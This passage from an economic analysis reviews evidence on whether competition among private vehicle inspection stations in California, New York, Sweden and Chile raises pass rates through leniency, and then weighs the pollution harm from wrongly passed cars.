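Across all the firms, one more failed inspection a month reduced long-run inspection revenue by an average of $97.69 a month and profit by $46.71. These figures exclude any lost repair and servicing business.

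Hubbard also calculated that an independent garage would lose half its customers if it failed 24% of cars instead of 16%, because 24% is one and a half times 16%. But an elasticity describes small changes, and this one is large. If the elasticity stays at −1 over the whole range, the garage loses a third of its customers, and its 100 inspections a month fall to 67. It then fails 24% of those, or 16 cars, the same number as before. On these figures, the stricter garage loses a third of its inspection fees and gains no repair jobs.

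This wider effect is much less certain than the effect of a fail on the owner's own return. Simple counts of more than a thousand cars show the difference in return rates, but the estimated effect of a firm's failure rate comes from comparing only 29 firms, three of which did more than half of the inspections. In the raw figures, firms with higher failure rates tended to have more customers, the opposite of the estimated effect, and the busiest firm failed a quarter of its cars. Hubbard attributes this mainly to the new-car dealers, which charged high prices and inspected newer, cleaner cars. But when he let the effect vary by type of firm, owners seemed to prefer service stations with high failure rates.

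Strict and lenient firms may also differ in ways the data do not show, such as whether they offer free retests. Economists try to correct for this with an instrument, a variable that affects a firm's price or failure rate but does not otherwise influence customers' choices. Hubbard used the type of the nearest competitor and its number of inspectors as instruments. The estimate barely changed, with a 10-point higher failure rate now equivalent to a $4.47 price increase, but its standard error was about $32. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none, so this check neither confirms nor undermines the main result.

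The profit figure of $46.71 also depends on assuming that each firm sets its price to maximize short-run profit. For the tune-up shop, that assumption implies that carrying out an inspection cost the shop minus $23, which is impossible. Hubbard accepts that firms may not set prices this way.

### Comparing leniency with repair work

A garage that fails a car may lose future business but gain a repair job now. Hubbard thought $46.71 was within the range of what a firm could earn by repairing one more failing car. If the lost business and the repair earnings are roughly equal at the margin, that would explain why private inspectors help many cars pass but still fail some.

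Very little of the estimated $97.69 loss comes from the owner whose car failed. In Fresno, a fail reduced that owner's chance of returning by 16 percentage points, and the next inspection, two years later, would have brought in about $29, so the expected loss is about $5 in fees. The rest comes from the effect on other customers, for which the evidence is weaker.

The owner's servicing is worth more. Bennett and colleagues estimate it at over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and garages typically kept about half of that, or $1,100, as gross margin. But a garage that fails a car loses only part of that margin on average, because many owners come back anyway and many others would have left after a pass. About 42% of New York's cars returned to the same station the next year. If a fail reduces that rate by 11%, or about 5 percentage points, the garage loses about $50 in the first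 year. If returning customers have the same 42% chance of coming back each year after that, the total loss is about $90. By comparison, a $450 repair at the same margin brings in $225.

One owner's loyalty is therefore probably too weak to make leniency more profitable than a large repair. Leniency makes more sense when the owner would take the repair elsewhere or give up the car. Bennett and colleagues point out that a pass keeps an old car on the road, and that it will need more repairs than a newer replacement. Leniency is also profitable if owners tell other people which garages are helpful, as Hubbard's results suggest they do.

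### Firms with weaker incentives

If repeat business drives leniency, inspectors who gain less from it should be stricter. This fits Hubbard's finding that chain stores and firms with many inspectors failed more cars than small independent garages did. A mechanic who works alone gets all the later business from a grateful customer. In a shop with ten inspectors, the customer's next visit will probably go to a colleague, so an inspector who helps a car pass gets only a small part of the benefit. Hubbard describes this as a free-rider problem. The inspector still bears a personal risk, because California cites both the inspector and the firm when a car in a covert audit wrongly passes.

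Hubbard found an exception for late-model cars at dealers, where a federal warranty covered emissions repairs for five years or 50,000 miles. This exception tests the inspectors' motive more directly. Careless testing would have produced wrong passes for these cars too, so the absence of wrong passes suggests that inspectors were lenient to save customers money. However, dealers differ from other garages in other ways, and their customers seem to have been less sensitive to failure rates.

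In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) argue that governments can limit leniency by considering what else an inspection firm sells and how it controls its staff. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial auditors and of auditors who check working conditions or compliance with government programmes. Monitors tended to be more lenient when they had a long relationship with the firm they audited and when they had a chance to sell it other services, and a repair garage with regular customers meets both conditions.

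### Inspectors who change employers

Chains could be stricter because of how they manage their inspectors, or because they hire stricter people. We can separate these explanations by following the same inspector from one station to another. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) does this with data from a large northern state for 2003 and 2004. The data include 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one station and carried out about 868,000 tests.

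Pierce and Snyder first measured each station's leniency by its pass rate, adjusted for the mileage, age and model of the cars it tested. They left out tests by the inspectors they were following, so those inspectors' habits could not affect the measure. Some stations will have high pass rates by luck, so they also reassigned cars to stations at random 25 times. The real pass rates varied more between stations than the pass rates in any of the random assignments, which means some stations were more lenient than others.

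Pierce and Snyder then compared each inspector's results at different stations. When an inspector moved to a station with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, the inspector's own pass rate rose by about 2 points, or by 1 point in another statistical model. The change seems to have come within the first month, with no sign of a gradual shift afterwards. Inspectors would probably take longer to adopt new colleagues' attitudes, so the speed suggests that they were responding to instructions, supervision or pay. Pierce and Snyder could not tell these influences apart.

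Bennett and colleagues cite this result as evidence that leniency is mainly the station's decision. But the inspectors moved at most a fifth of the way towards their new employer's pass rate, so they seem to have kept most of their old habits. The true shift may be larger, because many stations test so few cars that chance affects their measured pass rates, which lowers the estimate. At stations with more than 1,000 tests over the two years, inspectors moved about 40% of the way, compared with 12% at smaller ones. Pierce and Snyder suggest this is because large stations have more formal rules or closer supervision, but more accurate measurement could explain part of the difference.

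The busiest inspectors, who carried out more than 1,000 tests in the two years, moved only about 10% of the way, while the others moved 36%. The employer's influence also looked nearly twice as strong at chains, although that difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the same inspectors passed about one fewer car in a hundred when they worked at a chain, other things being equal. Only about seven cars in a hundred fail, so this is a substantial change, and it suggests that chains are stricter partly because of how they operate, not only because of whom they hire.

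But inspectors choose where to work, so these comparisons can't prove that the employer caused the change. Someone who has decided to be more lenient might look for a lenient station. There is some evidence of such sorting. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition* used more than 3 million emissions tests and found that how long inspectors stayed at a station depended strongly on how well their earlier level of fraud matched the station's. In data on several thousand inspectors, Pierce found that those who committed fraud stayed longer in their jobs, as did employees of fraudulent firms. If a regulator closes a lenient station, its inspectors may keep much of their leniency when they move to another.

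### Help for particular customers

Some inspectors may also help customers out of sympathy. In *Robin Hood Under the Hood*, Gino and Pierce (2010) tested whether inspectors treated owners of ordinary and luxury cars differently. The inspectors earned about $15 an hour on average, according to CBS News, so most of them probably drove ordinary cars themselves.

According to the World Bank's *Robin Hood and bureaucratic malfeasance*, Gino and Pierce used emissions tests from 2001 to 2004 and selected 249 inspectors with more than 3,500 tests each, so that each had tested many luxury and standard cars. They classified cars by make, but counted any car over ten years old as standard because an old BMW is not a clear sign of wealth. They then checked whether each inspector's pass rate for either kind of car was unusually high. By their strictest criterion, 18 inspectors favoured standard cars and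 nine favoured luxury cars.

Even if all 249 inspectors were impartial, a test at the 5% level would wrongly pick out about six as favouring each group, and a stricter test would pick out fewer. The 18 inspectors who favoured standard cars are therefore hard to explain as luck, but the evidence for the other nine is less clear. These 27 are about 11% of the inspectors, so this kind of favouritism probably accounts for only a small part of all leniency.

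A financial motive could produce the same pattern. Bennett and colleagues found that owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch stations when rivals were nearby, so a station had less to gain by helping them. Gino and Pierce did not have enough data to separate the inspector's preferences from the station's, but they followed some inspectors who changed jobs and found that these inspectors favoured the same kind of car at each station. This suggests a personal preference rather than a station policy.

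They also ran an experiment in which students imagined a fellow student asking to borrow a parking pass, which the rules forbade. Participants were more willing to lend it if that student drove a standard car, and their other answers suggested that empathy and envy played a part. Lending a parking pass is only loosely comparable to passing a customer's car. People have also questioned the reliability of Gino's research. In *Living #121*, a statement about the paper, Pierce (2023) wrote that he had carried out the vehicle study himself and that Gino had run the experiment. He re-examined the experiment's data and found no evidence of fabrication, and a committee of the journal's publisher cleared the paper. Pierce is the journal's editor-in-chief, so the review was not fully independent of him, but the vehicle results do not depend on data that Gino collected.

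## How to test whether competition raises pass rates

Private inspectors can be lenient when the car's owner pays them without becoming more lenient when they have more rivals, because an owner who dislikes a result may find it as easy to switch to the only other garage in town as to one of ten. A government deciding how many stations to license needs evidence on whether more rivals make inspectors more lenient.

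Hubbard's comparison of private inspectors with state officials supports only the first claim, because the two groups differed in much more than the number of their rivals. Oliva's study of bribery in Mexico City assumes that the centres compete and doesn't test what would happen if there were fewer of them. Testing the second claim requires a comparison in which the number of rivals changes but the cars stay the same.

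Fair comparisons between areas with more and less competition are hard to find because firms choose where to open. A firm that earns money from repairs or retests might prefer a district full of old cars, where more will fail. Districts with many stations could then have low pass rates even if competition made every inspector more lenient. If stations instead cluster in wealthy areas with newer cars, pass rates there could be high even if competition had no effect. Researchers must also decide how far away a station can be and still count as a rival.

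### Comparing stations with more and fewer neighbours

Bennett and colleagues used 28 million on-board diagnostic tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Stations had an average of 1.6 neighbors within that distance, and nearly half had none. They then compared pass rates among cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, the year of inspection and the broad postcode area.

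Pass rates were 0.089 percentage points higher for each extra neighbouring station. About 93% of cars passed and 7% failed, so the difference amounts to about 1.3% fewer failures (0.089 ÷ 7). The effect was positive at every radius tested from 0.1 miles to a mile, but it shrank as the radius grew, which makes sense if distant stations are weaker rivals.

Bennett and colleagues accept that this correlation does not prove that competition raises pass rates, because firms choose where to compete. They therefore looked at groups for which competition should matter more or less than usual.

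| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra neighbour (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stations open to the public | +0.09 |
| Stations that test only their own fleet | −0.82 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 |

Fleet stations belong to organisations such as police departments, universities and electricity companies, which use them to test their own vehicles. They have no customers to lose, so nearby rivals should not affect their pass rates. Bennett and colleagues report that fleet stations did not become more lenient as the number of neighbours grew, and take this as support for their argument. But the pass rate at fleet stations fell by 0.82 points per neighbour rather than staying the same, an effect about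 nine times as large as the one at public stations and in the opposite direction.

Competition can't explain that fall. Fleet vehicles in crowded districts may do more stop-start driving and wear out faster. If private cars there also wear out faster, the main estimate is too low, because their poorer condition offsets part of competition's effect on the pass rate. But the fall also means that differences between districts can move pass rates by far more than 0.09 points, even after all the adjustments. The fleet stations carried out only about 133,000 of the tests and may be unusual, but they make the main estimate look less secure.

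New York let cars from model year 2000 and earlier pass with two readiness monitors incomplete, but allowed newer cars only one, so an inspector who cleared the fault codes had a better chance of getting an older car through. The effect of competition appeared only in the older cars, which suggests that inspectors with more rivals cleared codes more often.

This test compares all cars from 1996–2000 with all cars from 2001–2010. The newest cars rarely fail, so inspectors have few chances to be lenient with them, whatever the rule on monitors. Comparing only 2000 and 2001 models would make the test stronger by separating the effect of the rule from the effect of age.

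New stations need customers badly. In New York, 40% of them stopped inspecting within a year, and they could not attract customers with discounts because the state fixed the price of a test. Their pass rates rose more with each neighbour than those of established stations. But a new station with no neighbours had a pass rate 0.96 points lower than an established one, and each neighbour closed only 0.22 points of that gap. A new station therefore needed more than four neighbours before its pass rate exceeded that of an established station. New stations seem to respond more to competition, but most did not have higher pass rates than established stations.

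Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations, did not rise with the number of neighbouring stations. The table shows a small fall, which could be due to chance.

Competition also seems to have reduced the share of strict stations more than it increased the share of very lenient ones. Of the stations with no neighbours, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one neighbour. The difference in the share of very lenient stations was smaller and could be due to chance.

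### Following stations as rivals open

Comparing the same station at different times removes any lasting differences between districts. Sweden was a good place to do this because a state-controlled company ran every inspection station until July 2010, when the government opened the market to private firms. The number of stations rose from 190 in 2010 to 422 in August 2015. Habte and Håkan Holm analysed all 22.5 million inspections of light vehicles in that period, in a paper included in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018).

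Swedish inspection stations set their own prices and are not allowed to sell repairs, parts or petrol. If competition still raised pass rates there, the cause could not be that stations wanted to win repair work, and it would be harder to blame fixed prices.

The paper also used a much more realistic measure of which stations compete with each other. Habte used the addresses of 458,405 car owners to calculate how far they drove for an inspection. The median was 14 kilometres, more than 40 times the radius in the New York study. Two stations can compete for the same owners if their catchment areas overlap, so one version of the analysis counted every station within 28 kilometres, twice the median, as a competitor. Another used local driving distances, because the median customer travelled 8.5 kilometres in Stockholm but 41 in the remote northern municipality of Arjeplog.

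Following a station over time can still miss part of the effect of competition, because a firm might open in a town where the cars are getting worse for that very reason. Habte therefore used the population of the municipality as an instrument for the number of rivals. This means first predicting the number of rivals from the population, and then relating the pass rate to the predicted number instead of the actual one. The comparison should leave out any rivals that came because of the condition of the local cars.

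With these methods, one more rival at a typical station raised the pass rate by between 0.43 and 0.86 percentage points. The average pass rate was 70.9%, much lower than in New York because the Swedish inspection also covers brakes, steering and other safety equipment. One more rival therefore removed between 1.5% and 3% of failures. Later estimates from the same data, which assume that each extra rival has a smaller effect than the last, are larger. The rise is 0.8% without the instrument and 1.9% with it, or roughly 2% to 7% of failures, depending on whether those figures are percentages of the pass rate or percentage points.

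Population is a valid instrument only if it affects the pass rate solely through competition. That is doubtful, because a growing town may attract people with newer cars. The analysis adjusts for car owners' age, and the later version also adjusts for income and car age, but these are all municipal averages. The data record each station's pass rate and do not track individual cars. If a new station drew away the owners of old cars, the existing station's pass rate would rise even if its inspectors changed nothing.

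The count of rivals also has a flaw. It gives the average station about 2.5 competitors in 2010, when the former monopoly still ran nearly every station in the country, so most of those competitors were branches of the same company. In 2012 the state sold 70 stations to a private firm, and the former monopoly's owners divided the rest between two separate businesses. Many neighbouring stations then became real rivals, but the count did not change. Comparing pass rates before and after the break-up would have been a cleaner test, because the stations and the local cars stayed the same while the owners changed.

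### Following the same cars

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) tracks individual cars in Chile by their number plates, which stay with a car for life. It uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, carried out between 2015 and 2024. It excludes the capital, Santiago, because a city of seven million people is hard to divide into separate markets.

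The Chilean government decides how many firms may operate in each town. It awards contracts, usually for ten years, to the firms that offer the lowest inspection price, and no firm has ever charged less than its bid. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise. That leaves them few ways to attract customers apart from location, speed and leniency. Officials also make unannounced visits to each station about once a week.

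In 2023, 38 of the 59 markets outside Santiago had a single operator. In 13 markets the government added at least one firm during the study, mainly because the number of cars had grown. Unlike a private garage in New York, a new firm could not choose when to enter.

The basic test compares the change in a station's pass rate after a rival opens with the change in towns that gained no rival. In an invented example, a group of cars is inspected every year at a town's only station, and 90% pass in the year before a rival opens. Two years later, 94% of the same cars pass at the same station. Over the same period, the pass rate for similar cars in towns that gained no rival falls from 90% to 89% because the cars are getting older. The estimated effect of the rival is five percentage points, which is the four-point rise plus the one-point fall that would otherwise have occurred.

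Barahona and colleagues did this for all 13 markets at once with a regression, which in simplified form is:

*y*ᵢⱼₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ₜ + *g*ⱼ*t* + β*ₖ* + *e*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *y*ᵢⱼₜ is 1 if car *i* passes at station *j* in month *t*, and 0 if it fails. The term *a*ᵢ accounts for the car's usual condition, *b*ⱼ for the station's usual strictness, and *c*ₜ for nationwide changes in a given month. *g*ⱼ*t* lets each station's pass rate drift steadily up or down. The coefficient β*ₖ* measures the effect of the new firm *k* quarters after it opens, compared with one year before it opens. The remaining variation is *e*ᵢⱼₜ. The full version also allows cars of each model year to fail more often as they age.

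These figures cover only first inspections at the existing stations. The pass rate for smog checks, the emissions part of the inspection, rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half. The pass rate for safety checks also rose by about 5 percentage points, and the overall pass rate rose by about 10.

In Vallenar, a small and isolated town north of Santiago, the change is visible without any statistical adjustment. One firm inspected all the town's cars until a second opened in March 2017. The first firm's pass rate then rose sharply, and both firms' pass rates settled at a similar, higher level.

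The result is not due to bad cars moving to the new station. About 20% of cars in these markets went there at least once, and the pass rate rose by about as much among the rest, which stayed with the existing stations.

The estimate is less certain because pass rates began to rise about two quarters before the new firm opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the existing stations knew a rival was coming and wanted a reputation for easy passes before it arrived. This is plausible, since firms effectively know of an entry a year ahead. But in this kind of study, an early rise is also a standard warning sign that something else may already have been changing in those towns. If the existing station installed new machines or changed its manager at about the same time, for example, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of that change.

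The other concern is the allowance for drift. When Barahona and colleagues removed it, the estimates became smaller and noisier. They defend the allowance by arguing that machines deteriorate and local conditions change slowly over ten years. But it requires a strong assumption about what would have happened without a rival. Suppose a station's pass rate had been falling by one percentage point a year and stopped falling when a rival opened. Three years later, the pass rate would be the same as when the rival opened, but the estimated effect could be as large as three points because the model projects the earlier decline forward.

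Other statistical methods designed for events that happen at different times gave results similar to the main estimate. But only 13 markets gained a firm, so a few unusual towns could greatly affect the results. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the estimate of 5 points may be too high.

### Putting the results on one scale

A one-percentage-point rise in the pass rate means much more where 7% of cars fail than where 29% do. The fairest simple comparison is therefore the rise in the pass rate divided by the failure rate before the rise.

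| Place | Change in competition | Rise in pass rate (points) | Failure rate before | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | One more station within 0.2 miles | 0.089 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Sweden | One more station in the local area | 0.43–0.86 | 29.1% | 1.5–3% |
| California | At least one rival in the same nine-digit postcode | 1.8 | 21.6% | 8% |
| Chile | A new firm in the market | About 5 | 10% | About 50% |

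According to Barahona and colleagues, Hubbard estimated that in California the pass rate rose from 78.4% to 80.2% when a station shared its nine-digit postcode with at least one rival.

The last column is the share of recorded failures that disappeared. It is not the share of dirty cars that inspectors wrongly passed, because some dirty cars were already passing before the new rival arrived. If inspectors were already wrongly passing half of all dirty cars, a 10% drop in failures would mean wrongly passing another 5% of all dirty cars.

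The rows also measure different changes. A station in New York can have several neighbours, so the effect of one understates the effect of all of them. Bennett and colleagues calculated that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over four years if no station had had a neighbour within 0.2 miles, about 2% of the roughly two million failures recorded. The Chilean figure covers only cars at least ten years old, for which leniency matters most. The Swedish inspection includes safety, so the closest Chilean measure is the overall pass rate, which rose by 10 percentage points. About 26% of all cars outside Santiago failed the full inspection, and old cars fail more often, so the new firm probably removed less than 40% of old cars' failures.

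None of these adjustments closes the gap. The Chilean effect is still several times larger than the others.

### Whether the first rival matters most

Barahona and colleagues think the gap arises because the first rival has most of the effect. A firm with no rival can fail a car without losing the customer. Once a second firm opens, both have a reason to be lenient, and a third or tenth firm adds little. Stations in New York and California already had many rivals, so one more would hardly change their behaviour. Barahona and colleagues base their proposal to give each market to a single operator on this argument.

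Their estimates by number of firms give it some support. The table shows how many percentage points higher the pass rate was than in a single-operator market.

| Age of car | Two firms | Three firms | Four or more firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 15–20 years | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Over 20 years | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

For cars over ten years old, the first rival accounts for roughly 60% to 65% of the total effect of having four or more firms, and later rivals together account for the remaining 35% to 40%.

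The estimated effect of a first rival also comes almost entirely from two towns, because the regression compares each station with itself over time. Of the 13 markets that gained a firm, only Vallenar and Los Andes went from one firm to two. Nine already had two firms, and the other two already had three.

This creates a puzzle. If the first rival matters most, the average effect across the 13 markets should be small, because 11 of them already had competition. For cars aged 15 to 20, the table implies that a second firm adds 6.0 points, a third adds 0.8, and moving from three firms to four or more adds about 2.3. The simple average over the 13 markets would be:

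(2 × 6.0 + 9 × 0.8 + 2 × 2.3) ÷ 13 ≈ 1.8 points

The same calculation gives 0.8 points for cars aged 10 to 15 years and 2.1 points for cars older than 20 years. Giving more weight to larger markets would probably lower these figures further, since Vallenar is a small town. Yet the main estimate for these 13 markets is about 5 points.

The two results are hard to reconcile. If the table is right, a typical new firm in these markets removed perhaps 10% to 20% of failures, and the main estimate is too high. That would fit the smaller estimates that Barahona and colleagues found without allowing for drift. If the main estimate is right, third and fourth firms must matter much more than the table suggests, which makes it harder to explain why extra rivals had so little effect in New York.

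Hubbard's result can't show whether the first rival has a large effect or competition has only a modest effect at every stage. California has more than 3.4 million nine-digit postcodes, so each covers only a handful of addresses. A station with no rival in its own postcode could easily have had one across the road, and the firms in Fresno all had one within half a mile. The difference between 78.4% and 80.2% is therefore between stations with a rival next door and stations whose rivals were slightly further away.

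Hubbard's comparison with state officials fits the explanation better. Officials would have failed about twice as many cars as private inspectors did, which matches the halving of failures in Chile if a single operator behaves like a state official. But the match is rough, because early repairs probably explain part of Hubbard's gap, and officials, unlike a private single operator, have no profits to protect.

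Barahona and colleagues also repeated the New York method in Santiago, where ten firms ran 43 stations in 2023. They tested whether pass rates rose when a station had more neighbours within one, two or three kilometres, and found no clear effect. They think this suggests the market was already so competitive that another station made no difference.

This is weak support, because their estimates rule out only effects larger than 3 percentage points. An effect as large as Hubbard's 1.8 points, or 30 times the size of New York's, could have gone undetected. Even a precise estimate of zero would not rule out an effect of competition. People in Santiago may choose among stations all over the city, and if they do, the number of stations within three kilometres is a poor measure of how much competition a station faces.

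In New York, Bennett and colleagues also allowed the effect to vary with the number of neighbours. The first neighbour raised the pass rate by 0.27 percentage points, about three times their main estimate, and so removed about 4% of failures. Pass rates kept rising up to the sixth neighbour, where the estimates become imprecise. Because they fitted a smooth curve, they could not have detected a sudden jump at the first rival. But their main result barely changed when they left out every station with no neighbours, so the first neighbour was not responsible for most of it. As in California, a station with no neighbour within two blocks still had rivals within an easy drive.

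Sweden should be a better test, because it moved from a national monopoly to competition. The pass rate fell from 71.1% in the second half of 2010 to 69.4% in 2011, then rose slowly to 72.9% in the first eight months of 2015. Across the whole period, according to Habte, stations with no other station in their area passed 70.6% of cars, those with one to three others passed 69.6%, and those with more than nine passed 73.2%. These raw figures don't account for the condition of the cars or for neighbouring stations that belonged to the same company. Still, a large effect from the first rival should have shown up in them, and the clearest difference is between stations with a few neighbours and stations with many.

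Extra rivals probably matter less as a market becomes more crowded. The evidence that nearly all of the change comes with the first rival is mainly from two Chilean towns.

### Whether the extra passes could be honest

Competition could raise pass rates by making inspections more honest. A station without rivals might fail some clean cars to charge for retests, and a new rival would stop this. This could happen in Sweden, where owners pay for a retest. But the Swedish estimate did not shrink when the analysis treated stations without rivals as a separate group, so local monopolies do not seem to explain it. Chilean stations have even less to gain from failing a clean car, because they can't sell repairs and usually charge little or nothing for a retest.

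Competition could also leave drivers with cleaner cars. Most of New York's inspection stations are repair garages, so a district with many inspectors also has many mechanics, and owners there may find it quicker or cheaper to fix a fault before the inspection. This could explain two of the contrasts in the New York study, since older cars need more repairs and owners of luxury cars may go to a dealer wherever they live. It doesn't explain as well why new stations responded more strongly than established ones. Bennett and colleagues also raise the possibility that isolated garages are busier and have less time to help cars pass, through either honest repairs or manipulation. They think this is unlikely, partly because clearing fault codes takes very little time.

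In Chile, an extra station adds no mechanics to the town. The pass rate for safety checks rose by as much as the rate for smog checks, which shorter queues would not explain. A shorter queue might give cleaner smog readings because cars are still warm when tested, but it doesn't fix worn brakes or a faulty headlamp.

The time per inspection also fell by about 26%, from 25 minutes to between 18 and 19. Barahona and colleagues say this could reflect better service or less careful work, and that both probably played a part. An inspector who hurries will miss faults and wrongly pass cars without meaning to favour anyone. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum test time, but that would not stop an inspector who uses a donor car.

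There is separate evidence that some Chilean stations cheated. Barahona and colleagues reproduce a study by Cristine von Dessauer of emissions readings from two 1998 car models. Unusually many readings fell just below the legal limit or close to zero. Between 2015 and 2024 the government also cancelled three contracts because the operators had issued certificates without inspecting the cars. None of this shows that new rivals caused the fraud. Air pollution also rose in markets that gained a firm, as one would expect if the extra passes went to dirty cars.

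The Chilean ministry's records could provide a more direct test because they contain the raw emissions readings as well as the number plates. If competition makes inspectors manipulate more tests, readings just above the limit should become rarer when a rival opens, and more cars should produce readings far below their previous ones with no recorded failure in between. Oliva's test could show whether stations also began to use donor cars more often.

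## How to weigh the harm from wrongly passed cars

A wrong pass does harm only if a correct fail would have led to a lasting repair or taken the car off the road. If the owner would have found a more lenient station instead, or paid for a repair that wore off within a month, the wrong pass makes almost no difference to pollution. A government therefore can't measure the pollution caused by wrong passes just by counting them.

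The benefit of correctly failing one dirty car is roughly:

benefit = *q* × *g* × *m* × *t* × *h*

Here *q* is the chance that failing the car makes the owner repair or scrap it when it would otherwise have stayed dirty. *g* is the reduction in pollution per mile, *m* is the car's yearly mileage, *t* is the number of years the reduction lasts, and *h* is the harm per unit of pollution.

In an invented example, a repair cuts emissions by 2 grams a mile on a car that covers 10,000 miles a year, or 20 kilograms a year. If 70% of owners respond to a fail with a repair that lasts a year, and each kilogram does $30 of harm, the average fail prevents $420 of harm. If repairs, fees and the owner's time come to $295 per fail, the benefit exceeds the cost. But if the repair lasts only six months, the benefit drops to $210, which is less than the cost.

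### Whether repairs clean the air in California

Sanders and Sandler (2020), in *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs over Time*, looked for the effect of repairs in readings from California's air monitors. A car's inspection falls due on the anniversary of its first registration in the state, so the number of failed cars repaired in a given month depends partly on chance. As a proxy for repairs, which they could not observe, they counted the cars in each county that had failed and then passed a re-inspection in the previous 90 days. They compared this count with daily pollution from 1998 to 2009, adjusting for the weather, statewide changes and each county's trend.

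They also scored each station from 0 to 1 by how well the cars it passed did at their next inspection, two years later. The table shows the estimates from their 2018 draft, in parts per billion.

| Change in the county's air per 1,000 re-inspections | Cars up to model year 1985 | Newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide, ignoring station quality | −14.4 | −4.2 |
| Nitrogen oxides, ignoring station quality | −0.7 | −0.8 |
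| Carbon monoxide, at average station quality | −46.6 | +0.1 |
| Nitrogen oxides, at average station quality | −3.7 | −0.4 |

For the older cars, re-inspections at stations scoring below about 0.3 had no effect on air quality, but re-inspections at higher-scoring stations did have an effect. We would expect this if the low-scoring stations were passing cars without proper repairs, so it is good evidence that wrongly passing these cars did harm.

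Sanders and Sandler conclude that repairs to newer cars had no meaningful effect. Engine technology is a plausible reason, since repairing an average failing car from 1984 cut the carbon monoxide in its exhaust by about 14,000 parts per million, compared with 1,300 for a car from 2001. But the table supports the conclusion better for carbon monoxide than for nitrogen oxides, where repairs to newer cars had as large an effect as repairs to old ones until the analysis accounted for station quality. For newer cars, re-inspections at better stations also seemed to do less good, which makes little sense if the score measures station quality.

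The size of the estimates is also hard to believe. Los Angeles County had about 97,000 re-inspections in a typical 90-day period. At the rates in the second row, those re-inspections would have lowered nitrogen oxides by about 70 parts per billion, when the average level was 56. Repairs to about 2% of the county's cars can't have more than halved its nitrogen oxides. Either the estimates include the effect of something besides repairs, or they don't hold for changes this large.

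Sanders and Sandler had to scale up in the same way to estimate the value of the whole programme. They put its benefits at more than ten times its costs in 2002 but only about twice its costs in 2009. The ratio fell because old cars were disappearing while the cost of inspecting the other cars stayed much the same. They counted only infant deaths, which understates the benefits, but they may have counted some of those deaths twice, once for carbon monoxide and once for particles. They warn that the ratios could be far too high or far too low, and they trust the decline more.

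Their method also leaves out the effects of repairs that owners make before an inspection, which Singer and Wenzel included, and of maintenance that owners do on emissions equipment because they expect a test. Newer cars arriving from other states had emissions up to 20% higher than similar Californian cars, which suggests that these effects could be substantial.

### How long repairs last

*Cars on Crutches* (Mérel, Smith and colleagues, 2014) examined how much pollution California's repairs prevent. Sanders and Sandler cite it for the problem that a repair may not last until the next inspection, so most of its benefit could be brief. Giguere (2016) also cites it as evidence that many repairs that lower emissions do not last.

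The benefit of a repair depends heavily on how quickly its effect fades. A repair that steadily loses half its effect over two years still provides three-quarters of the full two-year benefit, while one that stops working after three months provides an eighth. As noted earlier, a fifth of the California cars that failed and then passed were failing again within a few months. This suggests that some repairs were very short-lived or never happened, although some of those cars may have passed by luck.

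Barahona and colleagues argue that repairs in Chile do last. They studied towns with a single operator, where owners could not easily switch stations, and compared each car with its own record. Failing an inspection raised a car's chance of passing the next year by 12 percentage points, and the effect was still about 4 points after four years.

However, this method would give much the same answer if nobody repaired anything. If each car failed exactly one of nine annual inspections, in a random year, it would be certain to pass the year after its fail, and so would seem to improve on its own average of eight passes in nine. Comparing many such cars with themselves in this way would produce a rise of 12.5 points after one year and 5 points after four. Real repairs may account for part of the Chilean result, but the result is weak evidence that repairs last.

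An owner whose car fails may also go to another station instead of a mechanic. In California, about 36% of cars that failed eventually passed at a different station, and those stations had slightly lower quality scores on average. The drop in scores was larger for owners who needed three or more attempts. One strict station may therefore achieve little if a lenient one is nearby.

### The cost of ending bribery in Mexico City

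In her 2012 draft, Oliva used her model of owners' choices to simulate a policy that ended cheating and made retests more expensive. The policy would avoid 1,443 tons of pollution and cost car owners $3.7 million, or about $2,600 per ton. She valued the resulting fall in deaths at $1.5 million, or about $1,000 per ton. The cost is high because all car owners pay it, while only a small share of cars become cleaner.

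The published version raises the estimated reduction to 3,708 tons and still describes the cost to owners as high. At the draft's value per ton, that reduction would be worth about $3.9 million, slightly more than the draft's cost estimate. The cost may have changed too, so it is unclear whether the policy would do more good than harm. The benefit estimate also leaves out illness, and any higher retest fees included in the owners' cost are income for someone else rather than a loss to society.

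The simulation changes two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ending bribery. If a government stopped the bribes but left retests cheap, more owners of dirty cars would keep testing until they passed by luck.

### Fine particles in Chile

Chile's old cars provide a test of whether wrongly passing cars built after 1985 matters. They were at least ten years old between 2015 and 2024 but were almost certainly built after that year, so they belong to the group whose repairs made little difference in California.

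Barahona and colleagues used hourly readings of fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across) because many monitors outside Santiago record no other pollutant. They compared towns before and after a new inspection firm opened, as they had done for pass rates. They left out the south of the country, where home heating, mostly with wood, produces more than 95% of fine particles in many cities. Seven of the remaining 17 markets had gained a firm, and fine particles in those seven rose by about 20%.

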